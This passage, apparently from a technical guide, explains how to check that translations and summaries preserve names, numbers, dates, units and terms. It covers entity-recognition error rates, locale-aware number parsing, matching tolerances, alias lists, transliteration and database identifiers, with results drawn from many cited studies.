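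| Hindi | News, 3 types | 0.675 | Mahesh and colleagues |
| Oriya | News, 3 types | 0.193 | Mahesh and colleagues |

Capital letters mark most names in English, but Arabic, Chinese and the Indian scripts have no capitals. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a recogniser must work out where each name begins and ends. These differences may partly explain why scores are lower for Chinese and Arabic than for English on OntoNotes, a collection that uses similar labels in all three languages. The higher Chinese score on Universal NER shows that the texts and the number of entity types also matter.

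Training on the target language can help a recogniser a lot. In *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a recogniser built for Marathi scored 0.91 on another dataset, while the best prompted model, Gemini, scored 0.69. Training on other languages helps less when they are very different from the target language. Blevins and colleagues found that recognisers trained on one European language usually scored above 0.60 on another, but did worse on Japanese and Korean. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) also reports that the benefit of multilingual training data depends on the script.

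Extraction can fail badly in Oriya. Two of the general language models that Mahesh and colleagues fine-tuned scored zero, producing Roman or Hindi characters instead of Oriya ones. A check that relied on any model in that study would miss most Oriya names.

### Legal citations, genes and chemicals

Recognisers can fail on specialised notation even in English. Skura and colleagues give the example of a citation to the *Oil Platforms* case. The whole citation is one item, though it contains the names of Iran and the United States, the type of decision, a volume of reports and a page number. Such citations often run to more than 30 tokens. The language models tested had an average F1 of 0.913 on UN resolutions, which have a regular format, but only 0.570 on case citations. GLiNER, a small general-purpose recogniser that takes the names of the desired types as input, scored 0.023 on case citations,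 partly because it can't process such long items whole.

A check that extracts a citation in fragments may still be useful. If it extracts "Iran", "1996" and "812" separately, it can detect a changed page number without recognising the whole citation. But it could also accept a false citation assembled from pieces of several real ones.

The 2025 paper on biomedical names reports that a language model fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 of 0.883 on diseases. In *DiZiNER* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 0.730 on genes and 0.637 on chemicals without such training. The paper's method, which refines the instructions where models disagree, scored about 0.80 on chemicals but slightly lower than GPT-5 mini on genes. Better instructions can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost without fine-tuning, though not for every type of name.

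### Language models as judges of labels

Where labelled text is scarce, a language model can review labels that another method produced. Plum and colleagues had seven models and two native speakers decide whether to keep or discard each of 500 labelled Luxembourgish sentences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 reached 0.62 against the speakers' final joint decisions, while the speakers reached 0.66 with each other before settling their differences. GPT-5 mini gave identical answers at about a seventh of the cost.

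Other models were much less reliable. Gemma 3 27B scored −0.29, partly because it discarded all 60 sentences that correctly had no labels. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.47 overall but discarded 52 of 71 good sentences containing people's names. Even GPT-5 kept none of the good sentences with names in the "miscellaneous" category.

When the team asked GPT-5 to label the text itself, it marked no names. Judging existing labels well therefore doesn't guarantee good extraction, at least for a 2025 model working in a small language. For a preservation check, such a judge is most useful for cleaning a recogniser's training data. Recognisers trained on the Luxembourgish data that the judge had filtered scored above 0.90.

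### How extraction errors spread

The simplest check extracts a list of items from each text and reports those that appear in only one list. Suppose that a recogniser finds each name with probability 0.9, independently in the source and the output. A faithful name causes a false alarm about fabrication when the recogniser finds it in the output but misses it in the source. The probability of this is

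0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

For an output with eight faithful names, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^8 = 1 − 0.91^8 ≈ 0.53

The check would therefore flag more than half of such outputs even though every name in them is right. With a recogniser that finds 99% of names, it would still flag about 8%. The check also wrongly reports an omission when the recogniser finds a name in the source but misses it in the output.

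In practice, the errors are not independent. A recogniser that misses an unusual name in the source will often miss it in the output too, which causes no alarm. If the source repeats a name, the recogniser has several chances to find it. For both reasons, 53% is too high for many texts. Patterns and glossaries largely avoid the problem because they treat the same string the same way wherever it occurs. If both texts contain "1,250", the pattern above finds it in both.

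Checking a second text can also reduce false alarms. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts an item as fabricated only if the extractor finds it in neither the source nor a reference summary. If both texts contain the name, the false-alarm probability falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. A preservation check has no reference summary, so it needs another way to reduce false alarms.

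The remedy is to search the raw source text for each item extracted from the output. "Eastvale Hospital" is in the record whether or not the recogniser found it there, so a faithful copy of the name no longer causes a false alarm, though a name written in a different form still can. To find omissions, the check searches the output for each item extracted from the source. Neither search catches fabricated names that the recogniser misses in the output. If the recogniser finds 90% of the fabricated names, the check never looks up the other 10%.

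The search has to match complete items. A plain search for "250" succeeds in the Eastvale record because those digits occur in "1,250", so an output with 250 patients would pass. The usual word-boundary marker in regular expressions doesn't prevent this, since it treats the comma as a boundary. Extracting the complete numbers from both texts and comparing them is safer. Names have the same problem in scripts without spaces. For example, 京都 (Kyoto) also occurs inside 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis).

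When a preservation check extracts nothing from an output, it should report the output as unchecked rather than free of errors, because the extraction might have missed something. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used spaCy, a common language-processing library, to find names in translations. Their relevant analyses excluded passages where spaCy found no names, because it might have missed some.

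### Why searching works less well across languages

A missing exact match is weak evidence of an error. If the source is in Arabic and the output in English, a search of the source for "Eastvale Hospital" fails even when the translation is correct, because the source spells the name in Arabic letters. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of evidence on passages that annotators had already marked as wrong. When a capitalised source word was absent from the translation, the marked error concerned a name only 18% of the time. Another rule, based on capitalised words inside the marked passage, was right 65% of the time for Hebrew to English but never for English to Spanish.

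If the check goes back to comparing two extracted lists, the false alarms return, and their rate now depends on the direction of translation. Suppose that a recogniser finds 94% of English names and 75% of Arabic ones, roughly in line with the F1 scores above. With an Arabic source and an English output, the chance that a name is wrongly flagged as fabricated is 0.94 × 0.25 = 0.235, which gives an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in an output with eight names. In the other direction, the chance is 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.045 per name, or 31% for at least one in eight. The check can still search the raw source instead, but it first needs the forms that each name could take there, which requires a list of aliases or a transliteration method.

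## Matching numbers, dates and units

Numbers are easier than names to compare across languages, because a program can calculate the value that a written number stands for. If a German translation of the Eastvale record contains "1.250 Patienten", a search for "1,250" fails, although both forms mean 1,250 patients. A check can connect them in four steps:

1. **Parse the written form under the right locale.** A *locale* is the set of writing conventions for a language and region. German groups thousands with a full stop, so the digits in "1.250" form one whole number.
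2. **Convert it to a value.** The result is 1250, which is also the value of "1.25 thousand" and "twelve hundred and fifty".
3. **Attach the unit and what is counted.** Here the number counts patients.
4. **Compare.** The check looks for a source item with the same value, unit and counted thing.

A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the source uses "1.250" for 1,250 patients, a check that reads the number by English rules gets 1.25, and the comparison fails even if every later step works correctly.

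### Converting written forms

Some written forms have one value, and others depend on the locale:

| Written form | Locale | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 123.456 | English | just over 123 |
| 123.456 | German | 123,456 |
| 1.25 thousand | English | 1,250 |
| 12.5万 | Chinese | 125,000 |
| 三千五百亿 | Chinese | 350,000,000,000 |
| two-thirds | English | about 0.667 |
| 67.2% | English | 0.672 |
| 3/7/1986 | British | 3 July 1986 |
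| 3/7/1986 | American | 7 March 1986 |

As Kaye points out, confusing the two readings of 123.456 changes a quantity by a factor of 1,000. The convention is clear from some numbers alone. The stops in "1.234.567" can only separate thousands, and the comma in "5,6789" has to be a decimal comma because four digits follow it. Interpreting "123.456" requires knowing the language of the passage, which may differ from the language of the document if a German report quotes an English table. When the right reading is unclear, a check could accept a match on either one, but it would then miss some thousandfold errors. A check that handles too few separators also raises false alarms. The rule check in *INVAR-Agri* flagged every altered thousands separator and every "N·m" written for "Nm".

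Words such as "thousand" multiply the digits before them, so a parser that stops at the digits reads "1.25 thousand" as 1.25. Chinese has units for ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so 三千五百亿 is 3,500 × 100,000,000, or 350 billion. In the example described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B translated it as $35 billion. A check that converts the amounts in both the source and the translation to plain numbers would find the missing factor of ten.

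Tang and colleagues scored translations without such a conversion, using hand-made lists of acceptable forms. For 2.82 billion, these include 28.2亿 and 28亿2千万. A list can cover idiomatic forms that a parser might miss, but people make mistakes when they write out long numbers. The paper gives 32,600,000,000,000,000 as a translation of 32.6万亿 (32.6 trillion), which is three zeros too many.

Number words need a separate converter for each language. Chinese fractions put the denominator first, so 四分之一 (one quarter) is literally "of four parts, one", and a converter that assumed English order would read it as 4/1. Codes should not be converted, because conversion drops leading zeros. The staff numbers 00326264 and 326264 have the same numerical value but may belong to different people.

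A percentage can also appear as a fraction of one. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a collection of solar-cell measurements that a language model extracts from papers. A check searches each paper for several forms of an extracted value and deletes the value if it finds none of them. For an efficiency of 21.3% it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "21%" and "0.213", and for 0.548 volts it accepts "548", the number of millivolts. Accepting "548" is risky if the search ignores the unit, since the number could also be a wavelength in nanometres. A check also needs to treat percentage points and percentages as different units, because a rise from 4% to 5% is one percentage point but an increase of 25%.

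The date 3/7/1986 has two readings because both numbers could be months. This is true of 132 of the 365 days in a year, leaving out dates such as 7/7, where the order doesn't matter. Kaye's scoring program accepted both the British and the American order. A check that did the same would avoid false alarms, but it would also pass a translation that had swapped the day and the month. Another date in the same document can help, since "25/7/1986" can only be in the British order.

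Units can change while the digits stay the same. In one planted error in *INVAR-Agri*, a tightening torque of 85 Nm becomes 85 N. A check should flag this, because newton metres measure torque and newtons measure force, so neither can be converted to the other. But 8.5 daNm equals 85 Nm, because "da" means ten, so a check has to convert units before comparing numbers. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit requires an offset as well as a factor, while converting a temperature difference requires only the factor. So 2°C is 35.6°F, but a warming of 2°C is a warming of 3.6°F. Currencies have no fixed conversion factor, so a check should normally treat a change from pounds to euros as an error.

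The check also has to compare whole units. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) tested language models that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. Its main scoring method searched for short strings, and five answers passed because a unit occurred inside a longer one, such as "Pa" inside "PaRMS". All five were correct, but the method would also have passed a wrong unit that began with the same letters.

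### When the parser makes the mistake

Parsing errors can be much more common than the errors that a check is meant to find. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined a program that marks answers to 96 tax questions. The program deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the stored answer was $259,487. When Xiao and Cai kept the decimal point and marked the same answers again, the number accepted rose from 8 or 9 to between 83 and 87 for each of the three models they tested.

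A second repair added four correct answers per model. The program allowed an error of about 10%, using a formula that divided by the stored answer plus 0.1. When the stored answer was zero, the formula rejected a correct zero and would have accepted 0.10. Any check with a percentage tolerance needs a separate rule for zero.

Kaye's study of English and German used a parser to rewrite model output. Five models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, each translated 700 sentences from European Parliament debates, medicines documents and news commentary. Value and format earned one point each, so a correct value in the wrong format could still earn one point.

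Kaye compared a plain request to translate with three other methods:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.3% |
| Formatting rules in the prompt | 53.3% |
| Step-by-step translation | 40.2% |
| Rewriting values with a date parser | 26.9% |

For the last method, Kaye extracted pairs of values from the source and the plain translation, passed them through dateparser, a software library that reads dates in many formats, and put the results back into the sentence. Accuracy fell by almost half. Part of the fall came not from parsing but from two models in the Salamandra family, which kept repeating a version of the prompt's example sentence about the release of results in July. Without those two, mean accuracy still fell from 66.2% to 42.7%.

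In English-to-German translation, rewriting lowered the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-4B, from 81.4% to 18.6% on dates and from 92.2% to 49.4% on numbers, while its accuracy on times hardly changed. Some of these losses may be correct values in the wrong format, but the rewriting still made many translations worse.

Tang and colleagues had the opposite result with a similar method. They asked a model to extract matching numbers from the source and the translation, converted Chinese and English number words to digits with two small libraries, and replaced the translations whose values were wrong. This worked better than giving the model conversion rules or asking it to work step by step. Part of the difference may be that large Chinese units have a single correct value, whereas many dates and separators are ambiguous. They also changed only the numbers that disagreed with the source. Using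 a parser to flag mismatches is therefore safer than using it to rewrite every value it can read.

### Rules with few false alarms

Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *SALTED*, developed a method for building rules that are almost always right when they report an error. They wanted to find rare translation errors in millions of sentences, where even a small share of false alarms would make the real errors hard to find. Each rule, called a *detector*, looks for one kind of error, and they narrowed the detectors until reviewers found no false alarms in a sample. As a result, a detector may miss errors it can't identify reliably.

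The detector for physical units uses a table of English units and their acceptable German translations. For example, "mile" may become "Meile" or "Meilen". If a unit from the table occurs in the source, one of its translations must occur in the output. The team ran the detector on translations of a million English sentences and had people review 100 of its alarms:

- In the first version, 72% of the alarms were real errors. Many of the others came from phrases such as "missed by a mile", which a good translation need not render with a unit.
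- The second version considered only units that follow a number, and 94% of its alarms were real. Some of the rest arose because the table did not list "Morgen", a traditional German measure of land, as a translation of "acres".
- After the team corrected the table, all 100 alarms were real.

Raunak and colleagues built similar detectors for 20 currencies and for the words "million", "billion" and "trillion". No table could list every numeral, so a program generates the acceptable forms of each number as it runs. It allows different separators, a different order of day and month, the 24-hour clock, and words in place of digits, such as "zwölf" for 12.

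The team then tested the detectors on 250,000 new sentences and a different translation system. All 33 alarms about units, all 4 about currencies and all 9 about large numbers were right, as were 62 of the 67 about numerals. The five false alarms came from oddly written fractions, such as "1.1/2 hours", which the system had correctly translated as one and a half. The detectors' precision was high, but the test doesn't show how many errors they missed.

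On a million sentences, the same system produced 405 detected errors in numerals, 133 in units, 84 in large numbers and 22 in currencies. The system won a translation competition in 2021, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. Raunak and colleagues also tested whether COMET-QE, a trained quality metric that needs no reference, would have found such errors. Of 100 confirmed unit errors, only 3 were among the 100,000 translations it scored lowest out of a million, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

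*SALTED* treats a change from 10 miles to 16 km as an error, because translation models can't be trusted to convert units reliably. A check that does its own arithmetic can accept this conversion and still reject a change from 10 miles to 10 km. *SALTED*'s unit detector also accepts the right unit anywhere in the output sentence. If a sentence gives two distances in miles and the German translation changes only one of them to kilometres, the detector misses the error because "Meilen" (miles) still appears. Checking each number together with its unit would prevent this.

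### Four matching modes

Once both texts are in comparable form, the check has to decide how close two values must be. The quantity part of *CHI*, the scoring method by Katwe and colleagues, uses four modes:

| Mode | What it accepts | An error it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equal values after normalisation, such as 2,500 and 2.5K | A number that the source uses for something else |
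| Within 5% | 2.5 million for 2,487,000 | 42 mg for 40 mg |
| Derived | A value that follows by arithmetic from source numbers | An invented total that happens to equal the sum of two unrelated numbers |
| Calendar-aware | A date for "last Tuesday", calculated from the publication date | The wrong week, if the writer and the program understand "last Tuesday" differently |

Exact matching compares values rather than characters, so it accepts 2400.0 for 2400.00. Like the other modes, it can miss errors where the output attaches a correct number to the wrong thing.

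In *CHI*, a number passes if any of the modes accepts it. Katwe and colleagues record what each number refers to, but use this only to choose between several possible matches. A preservation check should look for matches only in the source, but *CHI* also accepts them from a reference summary, so it could pass a number that isn't in the source.

When Katwe and colleagues compared 16 summarising systems, the quantity score had a correlation of 0.39 with average human ratings. Its correlation with consistency ratings of individual summaries was only 0.08. The ratings covered much more than numbers, and 81.6% of the summaries had the highest consistency rating, which left little variation to predict. Still, these results don't support using the four modes to judge a single summary.

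The 5% mode is the easiest to misuse. For the 1,250 patients at Eastvale, it accepts every whole number from 1,188 to 1,312, including 1,205, which is 1,250 with two digits swapped. If the check treats the year 2025 as an ordinary number, it accepts any year from 1924 to 2126.

Rounding gives a more precise test. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018), which describes a tool for checking articles against databases, counts a claimed number as correct if the true result rounds to it at some number of significant digits. If the true result is 1,250, a claim of 1,300 passes and 1,205 fails. But 1,000 also passes, because it is 1,250 rounded to one significant digit, even though it is 20% too low. Requiring at least two significant digits keeps the error below 5%, and only 1,200, 1,250 and 1,300 then pass.

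Both 1,300 and 1,200 pass as roundings of 1,250 because it lies exactly halfway between them and rounding conventions differ. Similarly, 0.125 can round to 0.13 or 0.12. However, the marking rules of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, reject 0.12 for 0.125 unless the task states a tolerance, but they ignore trailing zeros, so 22245.00 matches 22245.

The check should round the source value but not the output value. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal for marking verified numbers in chatbot answers, defines a rounded match as two values that are equal after rounding. With one decimal place, this accepts 5.74 for a source value of 5.7, although the source gives no basis for the extra digit. Similarly, if the source date is "March 2025", then "2025" is a less precise form of it, but "12 March 2025" adds a day that the source does not contain.

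### Matches by chance

The more source numbers a check can use, the more likely it is to match a fabricated number. Forty source numbers form 780 pairs, whose sums and differences give up to 1,560 derived values. Division gives up to 1,560 more, because each pair can be divided in either order.

Suppose a source contains forty whole numbers, spread evenly at random between 1 and 1,000, and a model invents another number in the same range. The table gives the approximate chance that the invented number matches a source number when the check compares it with all forty, and when the check uses only the four that have the right unit and are counts of the right thing.

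| Matching rule | All forty numbers | Four relevant numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4% | 0.4% |
| Within 5% | 75% | 18% |
| Sum or difference of two numbers | 68% | 1% |

With all forty numbers, a check that accepts any of these matches would pass more than 90% of fabrications. Numbers in real texts are less evenly spread, and many texts contain fewer of them. The financial articles Katwe and colleagues used averaged 11.4 quantities, and with eleven source numbers, the 68% in the table falls to about 8%. Still, the calculation shows why a check should use the unit and the thing being counted to limit the search from the start, rather than only to break ties.

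An operator can measure chance matches by comparing outputs with the wrong sources. Ye and Lin did this by pairing each datasheet claim with a model's answer to a different claim. Of the 600 such pairs for each model, 13 (2.2%) passed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 (2.8%) for GPT-5.1. Most of the false matches involved claims with short or common strings. A check that compared numbers alone would probably produce more false matches, because Ye and Lin also required the unit to match.

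Solatorio's proposal further reduces chance matches by making the model attach to each number a label that identifies one value in a database. The check compares the number only with that value. A number stays unverified if the model omits its label. If the model chooses the wrong label, a number may pass even though it describes something else.

### Tolerances by type of item

No single tolerance suits every number. Solatorio suggests exact equality for doses, one decimal place for economic growth rates, and approximate values in journalism if a word such as "about" marks them. The following defaults extend that idea to translations and summaries:

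| Item | In a translation | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Same characters | Same characters |
| Dose or machine setting | Same quantity, allowing an exact unit conversion | Same quantity, allowing an exact unit conversion |
| Date or year | Same date | Same date or a less precise form |
| Count, amount of money or percentage | Same value | Source value rounded to at least two significant digits |
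| Number marked "about" | Same value, still marked as approximate | Within 5% |

Doses and settings need a strict match because the reader may act on them. A nurse who reads 42 mg instead of 40 mg gives the wrong dose, and rounding such a short number does little to simplify a summary. Years also need a strict match because even a 0.05% difference, as between 2024 and 2025, gives the wrong year. Counts and amounts can be matched more loosely in a summary, where rounding helps the reader. The rule of two significant digits still keeps small counts from being rounded, so the 18 patients who withdrew can't become 20.

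Rounding is less justified in a translation, since the reader expects the original figures. If the client asked for miles to be converted to kilometres, the check can convert the source value and then allow rounding to the precision the client specified.

A general 5% tolerance makes more sense for repeated calculations, where small differences can arise without any mistake. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses one to decide whether a new analysis reproduces a published result, but replaces it with an exact value or an absolute limit if the published claim requires one. The method also records whether a claim gives a value or a limit. A preservation check should do the same, because "at least 18 withdrew" and "18 withdrew" contain the same number but make different claims.

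The safest approach is to start with strict rules and relax them for one type of item at a time. Solatorio proves that a looser rule accepts everything a stricter one accepts, and possibly more. Relaxing a rule can therefore remove false alarms but never add any, and the operator only has to check the newly accepted numbers for real errors.

Derived values need the tightest limits, but a check on summaries can't reject them all. Cao and colleagues found that most of the new numbers in one model's summaries of company reports came from legitimate rounding or arithmetic. The wording of the output can show which calculation to try. In Output A, about two-thirds of the 1,250 patients received atorvastatin, so the check should divide patient counts by 1,250 and ignore every other combination. The record has three smaller patient counts, 840, 410 and 18, which give 67.2%, 32.8% and 1.4%. Only 840,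 the number of patients who received atorvastatin, matches two-thirds.

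## Matching names and terms across wordings and languages

A program can calculate that "1,250" and "twelve hundred and fifty" are the same number, but it can't calculate that "Dr Ruiz" is Ana Ruiz or that "heart attack" means "myocardial infarction". For names and terms, a check needs rules or lists that specify which wordings refer to the same thing. If these are too strict, the check flags faithful outputs, and if they are too loose, it passes wrong names.

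### Matching within one language

Suppose the Eastvale record has one more sentence: "Luis Ruiz, a pharmacist, prepared the tablets." The table gives six ways to match names and terms, with examples of what each can get wrong.

| Method | A match it finds | A correct wording it can flag | An error it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "Ana Ruiz" for "Ana Ruiz" | "Dr Ruiz" | A sentence that credits Luis Ruiz with Ana's work |
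| Partial name | "Ruiz" for "Ana Ruiz" | "A.R." | "Maria Ruiz" |
| Acronym | "EH" for "Eastvale Hospital" | "Eastvale" | "EH" used for another hospital with the same initials |
| Alias list | "Eastvale General" for "Eastvale Hospital" | A nickname missing from the list | An old name that now belongs to another hospital |
| Coreference (linking a pronoun or description to a name) | "she" for Ana Ruiz | "the investigator", if the program can't link it to her | "Dr Ruiz", if the program links it to the wrong Ruiz |
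| Identifier in a database | "Lipitor" for "atorvastatin" | A synonym that the database lacks | A brand name where the client required the generic one |

*Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India, shows what exact matching flags. The human reference translations copied 842 names word for word. The translation model reproduced 814 of them exactly (96.7%), dropped 13 and changed 15. It changed "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is the same law, and "District Councils" to "District Council", which may be a different body. A matching rule that ignored word order would correctly accept the law's new wording, but one that ignored plural endings would wrongly accept the change to the council's name.

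Partial matching can accept wrong names when they contain an ordinary word. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes the rule that Nan and colleagues used for summaries, which accepts a name of several words if any part of it occurs in the source. "Northgate Hospital" passes under this rule because the Eastvale record contains "Hospital". It is safer to accept an output name only if all its words belong to one source name. "Ruiz" then passes, but "Maria Ruiz" and "Northgate Hospital" don't.

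The record has two people named Ruiz, so the check has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which one is meant. "Ruiz prepared the tablets" points to Luis. *Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) suggests this kind of disambiguation as future work. A simpler check can report the name as ambiguous and let a person decide.

Katwe and colleagues expand acronyms such as "WHO" before they compare names. Using a general list of acronyms is risky because "MI" means myocardial infarction in a cardiology report and Michigan in an address. Many documents define acronyms in brackets at first use, so a check should use those definitions before a general list.

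The check should count people and things, not mentions, because a text can replace a name with a pronoun or description. An output that names Ana Ruiz once and then writes "she" three times has kept her name, even if the source repeats it four times. Katwe and colleagues report that their program sometimes fails to merge mentions when the chain of references is complicated, which inflates the number of names and distorts the score. Pronouns also make it unsafe to compare sentences in isolation. A source sentence that begins "She gave 840 of them" is clear only with the sentence before it. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* compares each summary sentence with the whole document.

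### Concept codes for medical terms

Synonyms are often spelled so differently that string rules can't match them. The Unified Medical Language System, a medical database, gives each concept a code, so "aspirin", "ASA" and "acetylsalicylic acid" all have the same one. A check can replace the terms in both texts with their codes and compare these.

Katwe and colleagues tried this on one medical example with two summaries. The good summary used synonyms for the source's terms, including "heart attack" and Glucophage, a brand name for metformin. The bad summary invented medical conditions. They scored both summaries with and without the codes:

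| Score | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
| Names and terms, plain matching | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| Names and terms, concept codes | 0.470 | 0.345 |
| Overall score, plain matching | 0.299 | 0.339 |
| Overall score, concept codes | 0.353 | 0.357 |

Plain matching ranked the bad summary higher because it counted every synonym in the good one as a fabrication. Matching by codes ranked the good summary higher on names and terms. A score of 0.470 is better than it looks, since the formula gives only about 0.50 even when the source, reference and output contain exactly the same names. But the overall score, which also covers quantities and the relations between names, was still slightly higher for the bad summary.

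The benefit was much smaller on ordinary texts. Over 50 medical articles, the codes raised the score for names and terms by an average of 0.007, although 88% of the articles improved and one with many synonyms gained 0.11. Most of the summaries probably reused the source's terms, so the codes had few synonyms to match. Katwe and colleagues don't report whether the higher scores agreed better with human judgements of those articles. Concept codes seem most useful when the output is meant to use different words from the source, as when a model rewrites a doctor's notes for a patient.

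### Legal citations

Matching is nearly exact when the items have official identifiers. Court decisions in Europe can have a European Case Law Identifier, and EU documents have a CELEX number. Two differently worded citations of the same decision therefore map to the same code.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used such codes to check a language model that extracted legal issues and citations from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. Their program accepts a citation if any of three tests succeeds:

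1. **Text.** The citation occurs in the judgment once the program has removed capitals, spaces and punctuation from both.
2. **Identifier.** Linkoln, a library that parses Italian legal citations, finds the same identifier in the judgment.
3. **Number and year.** The citation's number occurs in the judgment, with its year within 100 characters.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no identifiers, so two tax-law experts compiled a list of 182 principles and their variant names. The program keeps a principle only if it is on the list and occurs in the judgment.

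The experts checked all 264 citations that the model extracted from 50 judgments and marked 31 as wrong. The program removed 29 of these, along with 7 of the 233 valid citations. The share of wrong citations fell from 11.7% to 0.9%.

These figures include some errors that a preservation check would not look for. Twenty of the 31 wrong citations were supposed principles, and 12 of those were phrases from the judgment that weren't legal principles. The remaining 235 citations, to laws, cases and official guidance, are a better test. The model had fabricated 11 of them, and the program caught 9. The two it missed had a number and year that occurred in the judgment but named the wrong court or authority, so the loosest test accepted them. Requiring the authority to match would have caught them, but the program would then reject some valid citations that abbreviate a court's name.

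### One name in Russian

When the output is in another script, the check must also match each name to its *transliteration*, which is the name written in the letters of that script. If a model translates the Eastvale record into Russian, "Ana Ruiz" should become "Ана Руис". Russian nouns and many names also change their endings with their role in the sentence, so "by Ana Ruiz" is "Аной Руис".

One way to compare the names is to convert the Russian letters back to Roman ones and count the edits, meaning the letters to insert, delete or replace:

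| Name in the output | In Roman letters | Edits from "Ana Ruiz" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ана Руис | Ana Ruis | 1 | yes |
| Ина Руис | Ina Ruis | 2 | no, a different first name |
| Аной Руис | Anoy Ruis | 3 | yes |

No single edit limit accepts the correct names and rejects the wrong one. A limit of one flags the correct "Аной Руис", and a limit of three accepts the wrong "Ина Руис". If the check first reduces "Аной" to its dictionary form, "Ана", both correct forms are one edit away, so a limit of one accepts them and still flags "Ина Руис".

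The check can also go in the other direction and generate the Russian forms that "Ana Ruiz" could take, much as the rules in *SALTED* generate the acceptable forms of a number. This requires some grammar, because Ana's surname stays "Руис" in every grammatical role but Luis's changes, so "by Luis Ruiz" is "Луисом Руисом". "Eastvale Hospital" needs two methods, because a translator would normally translate "Hospital" and transliterate "Eastvale".

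Some scripts don't determine how a name is pronounced. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), Bae, Kil and colleagues studied translations of the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, the daily record of Korea's royal secretariat, written in Chinese characters. A transliteration library reads the character 沈 as "chim", as in the word for sinking, but as a surname it is read "Sim". The library therefore turns an official called Sim-yeol into a nonexistent person called Chim-yeol.

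Bae and colleagues compared automatic readings of 527 names with those in a human translation. For the 370 names in a database of historical people, the readings differed in 2.2% of cases. For the other 157, the readings came from the library and differed in 31.2% of cases. A check that used the library would flag many correct names and pass many wrong ones.

The study also shows why a check should not use the same name list as the translating model. Bae and colleagues put a list of Korean names into the prompt. When the list contained the wrong name "Chim-yeol", the model was told to write it, and scoring against the same list marked it as correct. Qwen3-8B scored 0.944 against its own list but only 0.348 on expert-marked names missing from the list. Those names were also more obscure, which explains part of the gap.

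### Translated names and shared identifiers

Transliteration doesn't help when a name has a different form in each language. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il Giovane Holden*, literally "The Young Holden", and the French title is *L'Attrape-cœurs*. Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, built a test around names whose English form differs by at least half, measured in edits, from the forms in French, German, Italian and Spanish. A check that allowed only small spelling differences would flag every correct translation of these names.

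A literal translation of a name can be wrong. Under the annotation guidelines in *TailNLG* (2026), a translated name is acceptable if speakers of the target language commonly use it. "Christ the Redeemer" is therefore correct for the statue that Italians call "Cristo Redentore", but "Wolfy Albert" is wrong for the Italian comic character Lupo Alberto. A program can't determine which names are in use from the words alone, so it needs a list of them.

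Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, provides such a list for millions of people, places and works. Each entry has an identifier and lists names and aliases in many languages. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) uses the identifier Q513 to connect "Mount Everest" with 珠穆朗玛峰 in Chinese and "Il monte Everest" in Italian. Bae and colleagues describe KoBE, a 2020 evaluation method that looks up the names in the source and the translation in a multilingual database, then counts how many of the source's entries reappear in the translation. Because a translation could raise this score by adding extra names, KoBE penalizes translations that have too many.

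Matching by identifier works only if the check finds the right entry. The tables in the Wikipedia study had links to follow, but ordinary text has none, and many entries share a name. Conia and colleagues faced the same problem when they built a system to look up names for a translation model. They stored a description with each name and trained the system to distinguish entries with the same name.

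Names other than the database's preferred one can also be correct. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Wikidata's default names depend on language and culture and are sometimes debatable. For books and films, the Czech and Croatian entries slightly favour translated titles, so a check that accepted only the default could flag a translation that reasonably kept the English title. Accepting all the listed aliases avoids many of these false alarms.

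Missing entries are harder to deal with. *SQuIREL* (2026), which measures how complete Wikidata's entries are, treats a name in a given language as the minimum for finding an entry in that language. Most patients, clinicians and small companies have no entry at all, so the check has to use transliteration instead. In the Korean study, nearly all the wrong readings came from names missing from the database.

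A language model can also judge whether two names match. *Debate to Align* (2026), which links entries between databases, prompts the model to consider translations, former names, acronyms, nicknames and different transliteration systems. The prompt also tells the model not to match two things just because they belong to the same category, such as two dialects, and to abstain if the names alone aren't enough to decide. Letting the model abstain is also useful in a preservation check, because the undecided names can be sent to a person.

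### Aligning terms with their translations

Technical terms are harder to list than names because writers shorten and rephrase them. *Word alignment* removes the need for a complete list by finding which words in the translation correspond to each word in the source. Modern aligners use *multilingual embeddings*, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers, even in different languages. This lets an aligner link "reinforcement learning" to "apprentissage par renforcement" without a dictionary.

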